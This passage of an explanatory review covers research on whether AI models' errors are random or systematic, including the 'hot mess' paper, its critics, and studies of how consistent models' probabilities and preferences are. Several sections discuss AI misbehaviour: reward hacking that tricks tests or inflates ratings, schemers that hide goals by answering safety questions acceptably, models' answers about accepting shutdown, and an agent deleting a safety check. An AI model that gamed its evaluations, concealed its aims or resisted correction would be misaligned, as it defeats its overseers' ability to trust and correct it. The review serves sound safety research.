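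An agent may also fail to look for information it lacks. Perhaps nobody mentioned the archive, but one query would have shown that another program reads it every hour. In its shortest vending run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly assumed, without checking, that its orders had arrived. The proposed test gives the agent an explicit way to ask for more information before a risky action. If the agent asks and then avoids the harm, the original failure came from not seeking that information.

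Finally, an agent may take all the relevant information into account and still misjudge the case. For example, it may give the instruction to free up space more weight than the fact that the archive is the only copy, perhaps because its training included few such conflicts. This mechanism has no separate test, but it would account for the failures that remain after both of the other interventions.

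The proposal's author expected lost information to explain most of the failures, especially in long runs, and misjudgement to explain few. But the author had not run the tests, and nobody in the discussion that followed reported doing so. The results could also be hard to interpret, because a reminder just before a decision both restores lost information and signals that it is important. That signal might correct an agent that remembered the warning but gave it too little weight. Researchers could check for this by inserting equally prominent reminders about something irrelevant.

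Misjudgement may not even contribute to error-incoherence. An agent that always values free space above old records will delete the archive on every run, which is bias. An agent's behaviour will differ between runs only if it values the two so equally that small random differences decide what it does.

If the author is right about which mechanism is most common, researchers who concentrate on giving AI better values are working on the rarest one. A commenter defended them, arguing that developers will fix lost information anyway because customers want agents that remember their instructions. The same commenter thought failing to look deserved more attention, and compared it to recklessness in a person. The author suspected that training encourages this failure, because training tasks usually allow retries and can rarely be ruined by a single careless action.

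### From accident to catastrophe

Losing a company's database is an accident, but erratic agents would cause a catastrophe only if many of them failed together or one failure were enormous. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent run 1,000 water-treatment plants, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. The danger depends on whether the copies fail independently or share a flaw that makes them all fail together on 1 percent of days.

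| | Copies fail independently | Copies share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no copy fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1% |

The average is the same, but the worst case is very different. If ten plants fail, their neighbours can send water and engineers, but if all of them fail, nobody has any to spare. This is a good argument for the hot-mess view, because random errors are much less likely than shared ones to cause failures everywhere at once.

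Real failures will often fall between these extremes. If the correlation between any two copies' failures is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(1000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ)).

With no correlation, this is about 3, so the number of failures is usually close to ten. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10. Copies of the same model can easily have correlated failures, since they may all receive the same faulty update or read the same misleading web page. Maas recommended using a variety of AI systems to reduce this risk. But Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models grow more capable, so buying from several developers may help less than it seems.

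Independent errors don't protect people when a single failure could be catastrophic. If any of the 1,000 copies could poison a whole region's water, the shared flaw in the table would be safer, because it leaves a 99 percent chance that nothing goes wrong on a given day. With independent failures, at least one copy is almost certain to fail that day. Whether a single failure could do that much harm depends mainly on what people let one agent control.

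A small failure can also spread through a chain of reactions between agents. Suppose each failure sets off r further failures on average. Ten initial failures then lead to a total of about

10 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 10 / (1 − r),

as long as r is below 1. The total is 20 if r is 0.5 and 100 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the failures can keep multiplying until they have reached most of the agents, even though the first ten were independent. Financial markets have had crashes in which trading programs reacted to one another within moments. Maas discusses the possibility of a "flash war", in which competing military systems escalate a conflict in the same way.

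The person who proposed the three mechanisms described a slower route. If companies put mediocre agents into everything, the constant small failures might take up so much of society's attention that it could no longer deal with larger problems. This route is speculative, and unlike the poisoned water supply, it would leave people time to notice and withdraw the agents.

Perrow's framework suggests slowing the chain down. Bianchi and colleagues propose a screen where a person confirms an action before the system carries it out, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses limiting AI's autonomy, its speed and its use in functions important to society. Maas thought AI was less prone to runaway accidents where human institutions act on its decisions slowly, as courts do. But people who confirm hundreds of correct requests may approve the next one by habit. Maas gives the example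 of the Patriot air-defence system, which misidentified and shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Gulf War. Its operators tended to trust it without question. In war, each side also has a reason to remove the pause, because the side that waits for a person to confirm may lose.

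## Do language models' errors become more random as models and tasks grow?

Whether incoherence protects people depends partly on whether an AI's failures repeat or differ from run to run. Hägele and colleagues had language models attempt the same questions and coding tasks at least 30 times each, and measured how much of the models' error repeated and how much varied randomly. On every kind of task, errors tended to become more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models, however, did not consistently make more random errors than smaller ones.

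### How the measure works

Statisticians usually use bias and variance to compare the results of training a model many times on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead gave a single trained model the same task repeatedly. On multiple-choice tests, they varied the random sampling of answers and the worked examples before each question, collecting three answers for each of ten sets of examples. On coding tasks and safety questions, they varied only the random sampling.

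The simplest version of the measure uses squared error. Suppose a question has two options, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. A model that answers correctly with probability p has an average score of p, so

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p).

The squared bias comes from the gap between the model's average score and a perfect score, and the variance from the scatter of individual answers around that average. Together they add up to the error. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error:

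p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

A model that always picks the wrong answer has p = 0 and scores 0, because all of its error is bias. A model that is right half the time scores 0.5, and one that is right 99 times in 100 scores 0.99. On a single question, the measure therefore rises with accuracy, though most people would expect something called incoherence to fall. With more than two options, the score also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. A model that never answers a four-option question correctly scores 0 if it always makes the same mistake, and 1/3 if it chooses evenly among the three wrong options.

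For a whole test, the researchers add up the variance on all the questions and divide by the total error, so questions with more error count more, and a question the model always gets right doesn't count at all. Accuracy therefore no longer determines the score, as these three imaginary models show on a test of ten two-option questions.

| Model | Chance of a right answer | Accuracy | Error-incoherence |
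|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% on every question | 60% | 0.6 |
| Large model A | 90% on every question | 90% | 0.9 |
| Large model B | 100% on nine questions, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 0 |

Both large models make a quarter as many mistakes as the small one. But model A's remaining mistakes are scattered across the test, while model B makes the same mistake every time.

The paper's main results for multiple-choice tests use another version, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini to give a probability for each option. The error on each run is −ln f(c), where f(c) is the probability the model gave the correct option, so confident mistakes are very costly. The average prediction, f̄, is the geometric mean of the model's predictions, rescaled so that its probabilities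 add up to 1. The error then splits as follows:

average of −ln f(c) = −ln f̄(c) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f).

The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. Suppose a model answers a two-option question twice, giving the right option a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.1 on the other. Its errors are 0.11 and 2.30, or 1.20 on average. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.3 for each option, which becomes 0.5 when rescaled so the options sum to 1. The bias is therefore −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The remaining 0.51 is the variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.51 / 1.20, or about 0.42. With squared error, it would be about 0.39.

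The squared-error and KL versions differ more when a model gives only a letter. A letter amounts to a probability of 1 for one option and 0 for the rest, which makes the logarithm in KL infinite, so Hägele and colleagues added a tiny number to every probability. With this adjustment, a model that answers a two-option question correctly with probability p has a KL score of about p / (1 − p) when p is well below one half, and close to 1 when p is well above it. A model that is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.6 with squared error but nearly 1 with KL. The researchers found the same general trends with both versions.

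### Errors vary more when models reason for longer

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. All are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

One test was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups, and calculated each group's error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model, though more steeply for some than others. Among the Qwen3 models, both the level and the slope were almost the same at every size, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly.

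SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. Each agent attempted each of 500 tasks 30 times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per attempt. Automatic tests checked the resulting program. Each test has only two outcomes, pass or fail, so the squared-error formula applies directly. Error-incoherence rose with the number of actions for all the agents. It started lowest and rose fastest for o3-mini, while for o4-mini it started highest but rose more slowly.

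A third set of questions concerned safety, such as whether a model would accept being shut down or having its training objective changed. With multiple-choice answers, error-incoherence again tended to rise with longer reasoning, but the results were noisier. The researchers omitted question sets without a noticeable trend from their plots, so the plots can't show how often the pattern fails to appear.

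They then removed the answer options and let the models reply in their own words. A separate program converted each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that replies with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers measured how widely the embeddings were scattered across 30 replies to the same question. They could measure variance this way but not bias, because there was no single correct reply to compare with. This time they showed results for every question set, and the scatter generally grew with longer reasoning, with a few exceptions.

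Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one multiple-choice question about being disconnected. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. The example shows that asking a model about shutdown only once can be misleading. But all these questions measure only how models describe their behaviour, and a model whose answers vary might still act consistently.

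### Is reasoning length the cause?

Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, and they were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. The trend might therefore come from difficulty. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. If a hard question misleads a model into the same wrong answer every time, its error on that question is all bias. On a single two-option question, lower accuracy reduces error-incoherence. These cases count against the view of one participant in the LessWrong discussion, who thought difficulty made the result trivial because any agent makes more mistakes on harder tasks.

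To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each model's answers to the same question at the median reasoning length. On SWE-bench, they split by number of actions instead. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with longer reasoning.

This is possible because different patterns of errors can produce the same overall accuracy. Suppose that on short runs a model always gets one question right and another wrong, while on long runs it gets each right half the time. Its accuracy is 50% in both cases, but its error-incoherence is 0 on short runs and 0.5 on long ones.

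Each half had only about 15 answers per question, although the researchers found that the measure becomes stable at around 30. Since both halves were equally small, the small number of answers probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

Another critic proposed that longer reasoning may come with more varied answers because of the questions, even if nothing has gone wrong in the models' reasoning. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for several. For example, a model asked which of four chemical reactions is fastest might apply the textbook rule in a short answer. In a longer one, it could bring in temperature, the solvent and possible exceptions, and end up defending any of the four.

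The experiment on reasoning budgets gives some evidence against this. A reasoning budget controls how long a model may think before it answers. OpenAI's models had low, medium and high settings, and the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 between about 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. Larger budgets made the models more accurate and, except in Claude Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. If long arguments simply made more answers defensible, larger budgets should have made the answers more varied. However, the companies don't publish how these settings work, and the settings may change how a model reasons as well as how long.

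The models became slightly more consistent when users allowed them more time, but much less consistent when they happened to take longer than usual. Length alone can't easily explain both results. A long chain of thought may instead be a sign that a model is stuck. Similarly, a student who fills three pages on a one-page exam problem is probably lost, even though giving the whole class more time helps.

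Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help because they give a model more room to go back and correct itself. To look for signs of this, they counted how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning. On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, error-incoherence was higher where the models wrote "Wait" more often, perhaps because they were second-guessing their answers too much. The LessWrong post *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* offers a different explanation, that models lose track of earlier information during long runs, but the tests it proposes have not been done.

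Averaging several answers reduced the randomness much more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance's share to about 3 percent. This follows mathematically whenever the answers are independent, so we learn little about models from it, but it does show that bias remains after voting.

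The finding about length is the paper's strongest. RobertM, who criticised most of the paper in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, thought the paper could honestly have reported this result. The finding is only a correlation, and researchers don't know its cause, but an operator could still use it as a warning sign and check an agent's work more carefully when a run takes much longer than similar runs.

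### Larger models gave mixed results

To test the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues gave 5,700 MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on the easiest questions. On the hardest, it stayed about the same or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

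The difference came mostly from variance. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups as models grew, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. For example, suppose a small model has equal squared bias and variance, and each tenfold increase in size halves the squared bias but reduces the variance by only a quarter. After two such increases, the total error has fallen by about 60 percent, but the variance's share of it has risen from 50 to 69 percent, so the remaining errors are more random.

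The researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 models. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. RobertM pointed out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. He thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise.

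Part of the pattern may come from how error-incoherence is measured. Suppose a small model gets each question in a hard group right 20 percent of the time, and a larger one gets each right half the time. With two options and squared error, error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5 only because the larger model answers correctly more often. On easy questions, the larger model may get all but a few right and always get those few wrong, so error-incoherence falls.

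Faulty answer keys would have a similar effect, because the calculation assumes that the official answers are correct. If the key is wrong on a few easy questions, a model that reliably gives the true answers will appear to make the same mistakes every time, and its remaining error will look like bias.

### The models trained to imitate an optimiser

The researchers also ran a small experiment that tested whether a model learns to aim at the right goal before it learns to pursue a goal reliably. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking small steps downhill. The bowl had four dimensions and curved 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest, which makes the path to the bottom harder to follow. The program produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each.

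They then trained transformers, the type of neural network that underlies most language models, to imitate these steps. The networks were tiny, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Each network read its current position as a string of digits and wrote out the next step in the same form. In the test, it followed its own steps from 4,096 starting points, without correction when it strayed.

Error-incoherence rose as the paths grew longer. The smallest networks eventually lost the path and stopped making progress, which limited their variance. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer, and as network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

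RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not a tendency to pursue a different goal. He argued that a network that misses the bottom because it can't work out the next step isn't misaligned in the way that worries people, and that the result gave almost no evidence about superintelligent AI. Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what distinction RobertM was drawing, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a particular way. A commenter defended the experiment as some evidence that models learn the right target first, but wasn't sure how strong that evidence was.

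RobertM's distinction matters here because the experiment gave the networks no wrong goal to learn. Every training path led to the same lowest point. In the platform game described earlier, reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, and the AI learned the wrong goal. A better test of which comes first would use training data that fit two goals equally well.

The variance in this experiment also differs from variance between repeated runs because it came from the different starting points. The networks always chose the most probable digit, so a network that started twice from the same point should have followed the same path. A network might therefore have high variance here and still make the same error every time it starts from a given point.

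### How selective is the claim about size?

The paper's abstract says that larger, more capable models are more incoherent "in several settings" and concludes that making models larger probably won't eliminate error-incoherence. RobertM called this a selective account of the results, because larger models were equally or more coherent in most experiments. He first wrote that coherence increased in almost every experiment, but softened the claim after a commenter pointed out exceptions.

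Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Greater intelligence clearly went with greater incoherence in two of the three settings that the paper highlights: the opinion survey from his 2023 essay and the tiny networks imitating an optimiser. Results were mixed in the third setting, actual language models, which is the most relevant to the question. RobertM's description fits the language-model results better than a general claim that larger models make more random errors.

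Sohl-Dickstein's own summary was more cautious. He wrote that greater intelligence "does not consistently reduce" the incoherence of errors on a fixed task, which the experiments support. He combined this with the finding about length to conclude that smarter models' errors should become more random, because those models will take on longer tasks.

This prediction combines two changes, longer tasks and more capable models, that the researchers studied mainly one at a time. Suppose today's agents can work for an hour and next year's can work for a day. The longer task should increase error-incoherence, but the agent's greater capability may reduce it, as it did on easy questions. A day's work may also be easy for the new agent. To know which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare each generation of agents on the tasks people give it.

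They also disagreed about how far small experiments can predict the behaviour of superintelligent AI. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that researchers have found regular relationships between a model's size and its total error, and that these often hold from toy systems up to large models. He expects similar measurements of bias and variance to be a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments. That is a good reason to make the measurements, but error-incoherence doesn't yet show a regular relationship that could be extended to superintelligence. The direction of its trend with model size depends on the difficulty of the question and, on the hardest questions, on the family of models.

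### Reward hacking and errors in the training objective

Hägele and colleagues proposed splitting bias into errors in the training objective and departures from that objective. Reward hacking is the first kind, because the model is doing what its training rewarded.

A better model can therefore have more total bias. Suppose a company wants a support agent to offer refunds that average £50, but trains it on customer ratings, which are highest when refunds average £70. An imperfect agent's refunds average £64. The error in the objective is +£20, and the agent's departure from the objective is −£6, so its total bias is +£14. As the agent gets better at earning high ratings, the departure shrinks to zero and the total bias rises to +£20.

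The experiments provide little evidence about how common such failures are. SWE-bench counts a repair as successful if the program passes the tests, so an agent that tricked the tests would be scored as having no error. Multiple-choice tests treat the official answer as the goal, which leaves little room for a gap between what people measured and what they wanted. The paper therefore gives a theoretical reason to worry about reward hacking, but its experiments measured other kinds of failure.

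Reward hacking can also be inconsistent. An agent that cheats on the tests in one run out of three and repairs the program properly in the others adds variance as well as bias. Researchers who saw only a high error-incoherence might conclude that the agent was making random mistakes, even though it was pursuing a high score on every run.

### Rare errors and hidden goals

RobertM also considered a hypothetical model that hardly ever fails, with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its error-incoherence is close to 1 because almost all of its error is variance. He saw no reason to be reassured that such a model wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests.

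Sohl-Dickstein thought this would be much better than if the errors were mostly bias, because if the model pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies or over time. He made an exception for goals that developers had trained into the model, including by mistake.

His reply is reasonable about differences between copies, but weaker about changes over time. He cited the finding that errors vary more on longer tasks, but that finding also comes from comparing separate runs, so it doesn't show whether a model keeps changing its goal within a single run.

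Some variation is also useful. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each option with equal probability can't be exploited. That player's results would still vary from game to game, so most of their error might look incoherent to a researcher counting wins and losses. The same commenter wanted variety when using a language model for creative writing. The paper's tests mostly avoid this problem because they have definite right answers, but many of the tasks people give agents have no single right answer.

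The earlier dispute about deceptive schemers applies to these experiments too. A schemer would try to answer the safety questions acceptably and make only ordinary mistakes on the science questions, so its hidden goal wouldn't show up as bias in the results. RobertM expected both bias and variance to fall as models improve, and thought schemers were possible whichever fell faster.

### What the researchers revised

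After the criticism, the researchers revised the paper and their online summary. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the summary, which he said they had put together much more hastily than the paper. The new version specifies throughout that the measure is the share of error that comes from variance. That share is separate from how often a model fails and from how consistent its successful runs are.

Hägele and colleagues also made the summary's main claims more cautious. In the first version, as RobertM quoted it, they called the results "evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. In the revised version, they call the results "a piece of evidence", describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the trend with longer tasks their most robust finding. They also replaced a point about the danger of unpredictability with the caveat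 that their method needs a well-defined target.

The abstract changed less. In the version on the ICLR website, Hägele and colleagues wrote that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. In the current version, they write that the models' failures become more incoherent. The abstract still includes the claim about larger models in several settings and the prediction that AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The revision cleared up much of the confusion about the word "incoherence" but kept the disputed inference from these experiments to future AI.

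### What would settle the question

The researchers did this work in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. The code and data are public, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. The finding about length may well still hold, since it appeared in models from several companies. But it would be risky to assume that an agent working for many hours fails in the same way as o4-mini did on a science question.

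A better experiment would compare several generations of models on long tasks, choosing tasks for each model so that all the models succeed equally often. Otherwise, a change in error-incoherence might reflect a change in accuracy. It would also compare the models on the same tasks, to separate the effect of a better model from that of a longer task. People would have to check the results against what they wanted, because automatic tests can miss reward hacking.

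The researchers should also look at how similar the failures are to one another. Suppose two agents each attempt a task 100 times and fail 50 times. The first agent fails in a different way each time. The second deletes the same safety check in 45 of its failures and fails in a different way in each of the other five. If the researchers record only success and failure, both agents have an error-incoherence of 0.5. But two of the second agent's failures, picked at random, have about an 81 percent chance of both involving the deleted check, while no two of the first agent's failures match.

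If more capable models' failures became less alike on longer tasks, even at the same success rate, that would strongly support the hot-mess view. If the failures increasingly led to the same unintended result, that would count against the view and suggest that the models were getting better at pursuing something their developers didn't want. Researchers would still have to find out why the failures were alike, since a shared gap in knowledge can also produce the same mistake every time. They could change the situation so that repeating the mistake no longer led to the same result. An agent that was merely mistaken would probably carry on as before, while one pursuing the result would look for another way to reach it.

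## How consistent are current models' beliefs, preferences and work?

Researchers need to know the right answer to measure error-incoherence, but not to check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, if a model gives tomorrow a 70 percent chance of rain and a 50 percent chance of staying dry, its estimates are inconsistent because they add up to more than 100 percent. Researchers have recently checked models' probability estimates and choices between outcomes in this way, and have compared how agents do the same job on different attempts.

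### Beliefs

Suppose an event could happen in any of several circumstances, exactly one of which is real. According to the law of total probability, the event's overall probability is the average of its probabilities in each circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z),

where z is a circumstance and P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is the case.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models obey this law when they have to infer the circumstances from evidence. One of his questions is about a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Two sources report that it will stay open, and one reports that it will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the models see how accurate some of the past reports were. Given this evidence, there is a 25.8 percent chance that one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette,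 is careful. The Gazette reported that the plant will stay open, so the plant has only an 11.4 percent chance of closing if the Gazette is careful, but a 37.4 percent chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Suppose a model gives the correct figures for all the parts, but answers 40 percent when asked directly about the plant. Dutch book arguments are about this kind of incoherence. A bettor could charge the model 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if the plant closes, buy the same payout from it for about 31p through separate bets on the two cases, and keep about 9p whatever happens.

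He measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which going from 1 to 2 percent counts about as much as going from 33 to 50 percent. The model that answers 40 percent has a gap of about 0.4. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had much smaller average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than 2 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.26, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, averaged 0.37.

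The gaps were tiny when a question stated every number and needed only a short calculation. They were largest for claims with several linked parts, where the evidence was given in words such as "usually" rather than numbers. Haiku's average gap on these questions was 0.80.

A model can also answer every part of a question correctly and still fail to combine the parts. In a question about batteries from two production lines, DeepSeek V4-Pro correctly estimated how well slow charging worked for each line. Its estimates implied that 60.5 percent of all the batteries would keep their capacity if charged slowly. When asked for that figure directly, it answered 67.35 percent, which was the share that kept their capacity among the batteries technicians had charged slowly. Most of those batteries came from the line that slow charging suited better.

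### Noise and persistent incoherence

Some gaps come from unstable answers rather than contradictory beliefs. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If a model's gaps are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average to zero, so the model is noisy but coherent. If the gap is +0.3 every time, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the model is persistently incoherent. Three wordings are too few to cancel the noise completely, so he subtracted the part that should remain:

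persistent incoherence² = average of (mean gap on each question)² − noise² / 3,

where noise is the typical spread of the gap between wordings.

GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26, but GLM's persistent incoherence was 0.11 and Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging over several wordings would therefore help much more with GLM. But the sample was small and the 95 percent intervals overlap (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini), so this difference is uncertain. Potash found persistent incoherence clearly above zero in four of the seven models: Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, at a much lower level, GPT-6.1 Sol.

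Noise and persistent incoherence resemble variance and bias, except that they describe how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not how accurate they are. A model that gave every source too much weight could produce probabilities that were perfectly consistent but all wrong.

Incoherent answers were more likely to be wrong. Potash had built the questions from known numbers, so he could also compare each answer with the true probability. When a model's gap was above 0.5, the average error in its direct answers was two to five times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. This is partly unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Operators can still use the gap to find doubtful answers when nobody knows the right one, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. Among the incoherent answers, Gemini's direct ones tended to be worse than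 its calculated ones, while the reverse was true for Haiku and DeepSeek.

When one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer than another, the gap was on average not clearly larger or smaller, although error-incoherence does rise with reasoning length.

Persistent incoherence matters for proposals to build safer AI from probability judgments. LawZero, a research organisation, is developing a system called Scientist AI that would estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals, partly by averaging over possible explanations. LawZero plans to train the system to avoid contradictions, which none of the seven models had been trained to do. If a developer used one of the less coherent models, taking more samples wouldn't remove its persistent errors. A fixed correction wouldn't work either, because the errors vary in direction from question to question.

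### Preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested preference coherence in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their analysis, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the model chooses x over y with probability

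Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50 percent when the two averages are equal and 84 percent when they differ by exactly the combined spread in the denominator.

The researchers fitted these utilities to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected if every choice were made at random. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

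This is the most direct evidence that preference coherence increases with capability, but it doesn't show that the models are safe from money pumps. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples. If 1 percent of those were cyclic, there would be roughly 200,000 cycles, and an exploiter would need to find only one.

The method also can't detect the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" has to choose one even if it has no preference, like the tenant who chose arbitrarily between the flat and the cottage. Mazeika and colleagues treated confident choices as a sign of completeness. To look for a gap, they would have to find two options that a model chooses about equally often, slightly improve one, and see whether the model still chooses them about equally often.

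The format of the question can also affect the answer, since some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked option A would seem indifferent between the outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct check, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to the two labels before it answers. If the model is indifferent and has no bias towards the first option, each label should receive half the probability.

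### Choices that change when an option improves

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each. For example, if an outcome were that a town's library opens three days a week, a better version might be that it opens five. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes, with 20 trials per pair. A model that prefers the three-day library to a new car park should also prefer the five-day library to the car park.

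Each outcome had seven versions, and the main measure was how often a model's preference for an outcome never fell as the outcome improved. This held in only 59.5 percent of cases on average, ranging from 10 to 80 percent across 16 model configurations. Yet when models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97 percent of the time. A model's preferences might therefore form a cycle, in which it chooses the five-day library over the three-day library, the three-day library over the car park, and the car park over the five-day library.

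Size didn't consistently help within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning did:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning also improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 from 80 to 71 percent.

The measure is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. A model with a 5 percent chance of a random dip at each of the six steps would pass only 74 percent of the time. The lowest score, 10 percent, came from a version of GLM-4.5 without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But overall, that model's choices followed the order of the versions about as closely as any other model's. The researchers scored it using its exact probabilities, so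 even a tiny dip could count against it.

The test can also overstate a model's coherence. A model that chose the car park over every version of the library would pass, even though its answers wouldn't show how it values opening hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average preferences changed unusually little as the outcomes improved.

The two studies are therefore less opposed than they seem, since both found that models' choices have a stable overall direction. Ajayi and colleagues found that, for about 95 percent of outcomes, a version's position among the outcome's seven versions helped predict choices they had held back. But the detailed order was much less reliable, especially on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text on these subjects. They also suspect that models react to superficial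 features of each prompt, but their experiment can't confirm this because they changed the content of the options rather than the wording.

The two papers' results on size don't directly contradict each other either. Mazeika and colleagues compared many models of widely varying sizes, while the clearest comparison in Ajayi and colleagues' paper is between three recent models from one company. They also point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which could make the small ones more coherent than their size would suggest.

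### Whether models act on their preferences

An agent can have coherent stated preferences without working to satisfy them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the utility measurements on seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told it that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

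The judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were able to do better, since the judges preferred their work 77 percent of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well. The models also took the sponsor into account, since they produced worse work when it promised to fund something harmful than when there was no sponsor.

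The experiment is limited because in three of the four groups of outcomes, the sponsor saved lives either way and only the nationality, religion or species of those saved changed. A model might rank these outcomes consistently but consider all of them worth its best work. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier research in which preferences did predict some behaviour, including advice about donations and which requests a model refused. Their result shows only that a consistent ranking needn't act as an incentive. An AI that ranks outcomes consistently but doesn't try to bring about the ones it prefers isn't the steady optimiser that the coherence view predicts.

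### Repeated work

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents do a job the same way each time, using models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The agents handled 26 customer-service requests for an airline, from a test called τ-bench, and answered 165 questions from another test, GAIA, that required web browsing and work with files. With five attempts at each task, the researchers measured three kinds of consistency:

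- Outcome consistency is whether the agent gets the same result each time. If it succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, it scores (2p − 1)² for that task.
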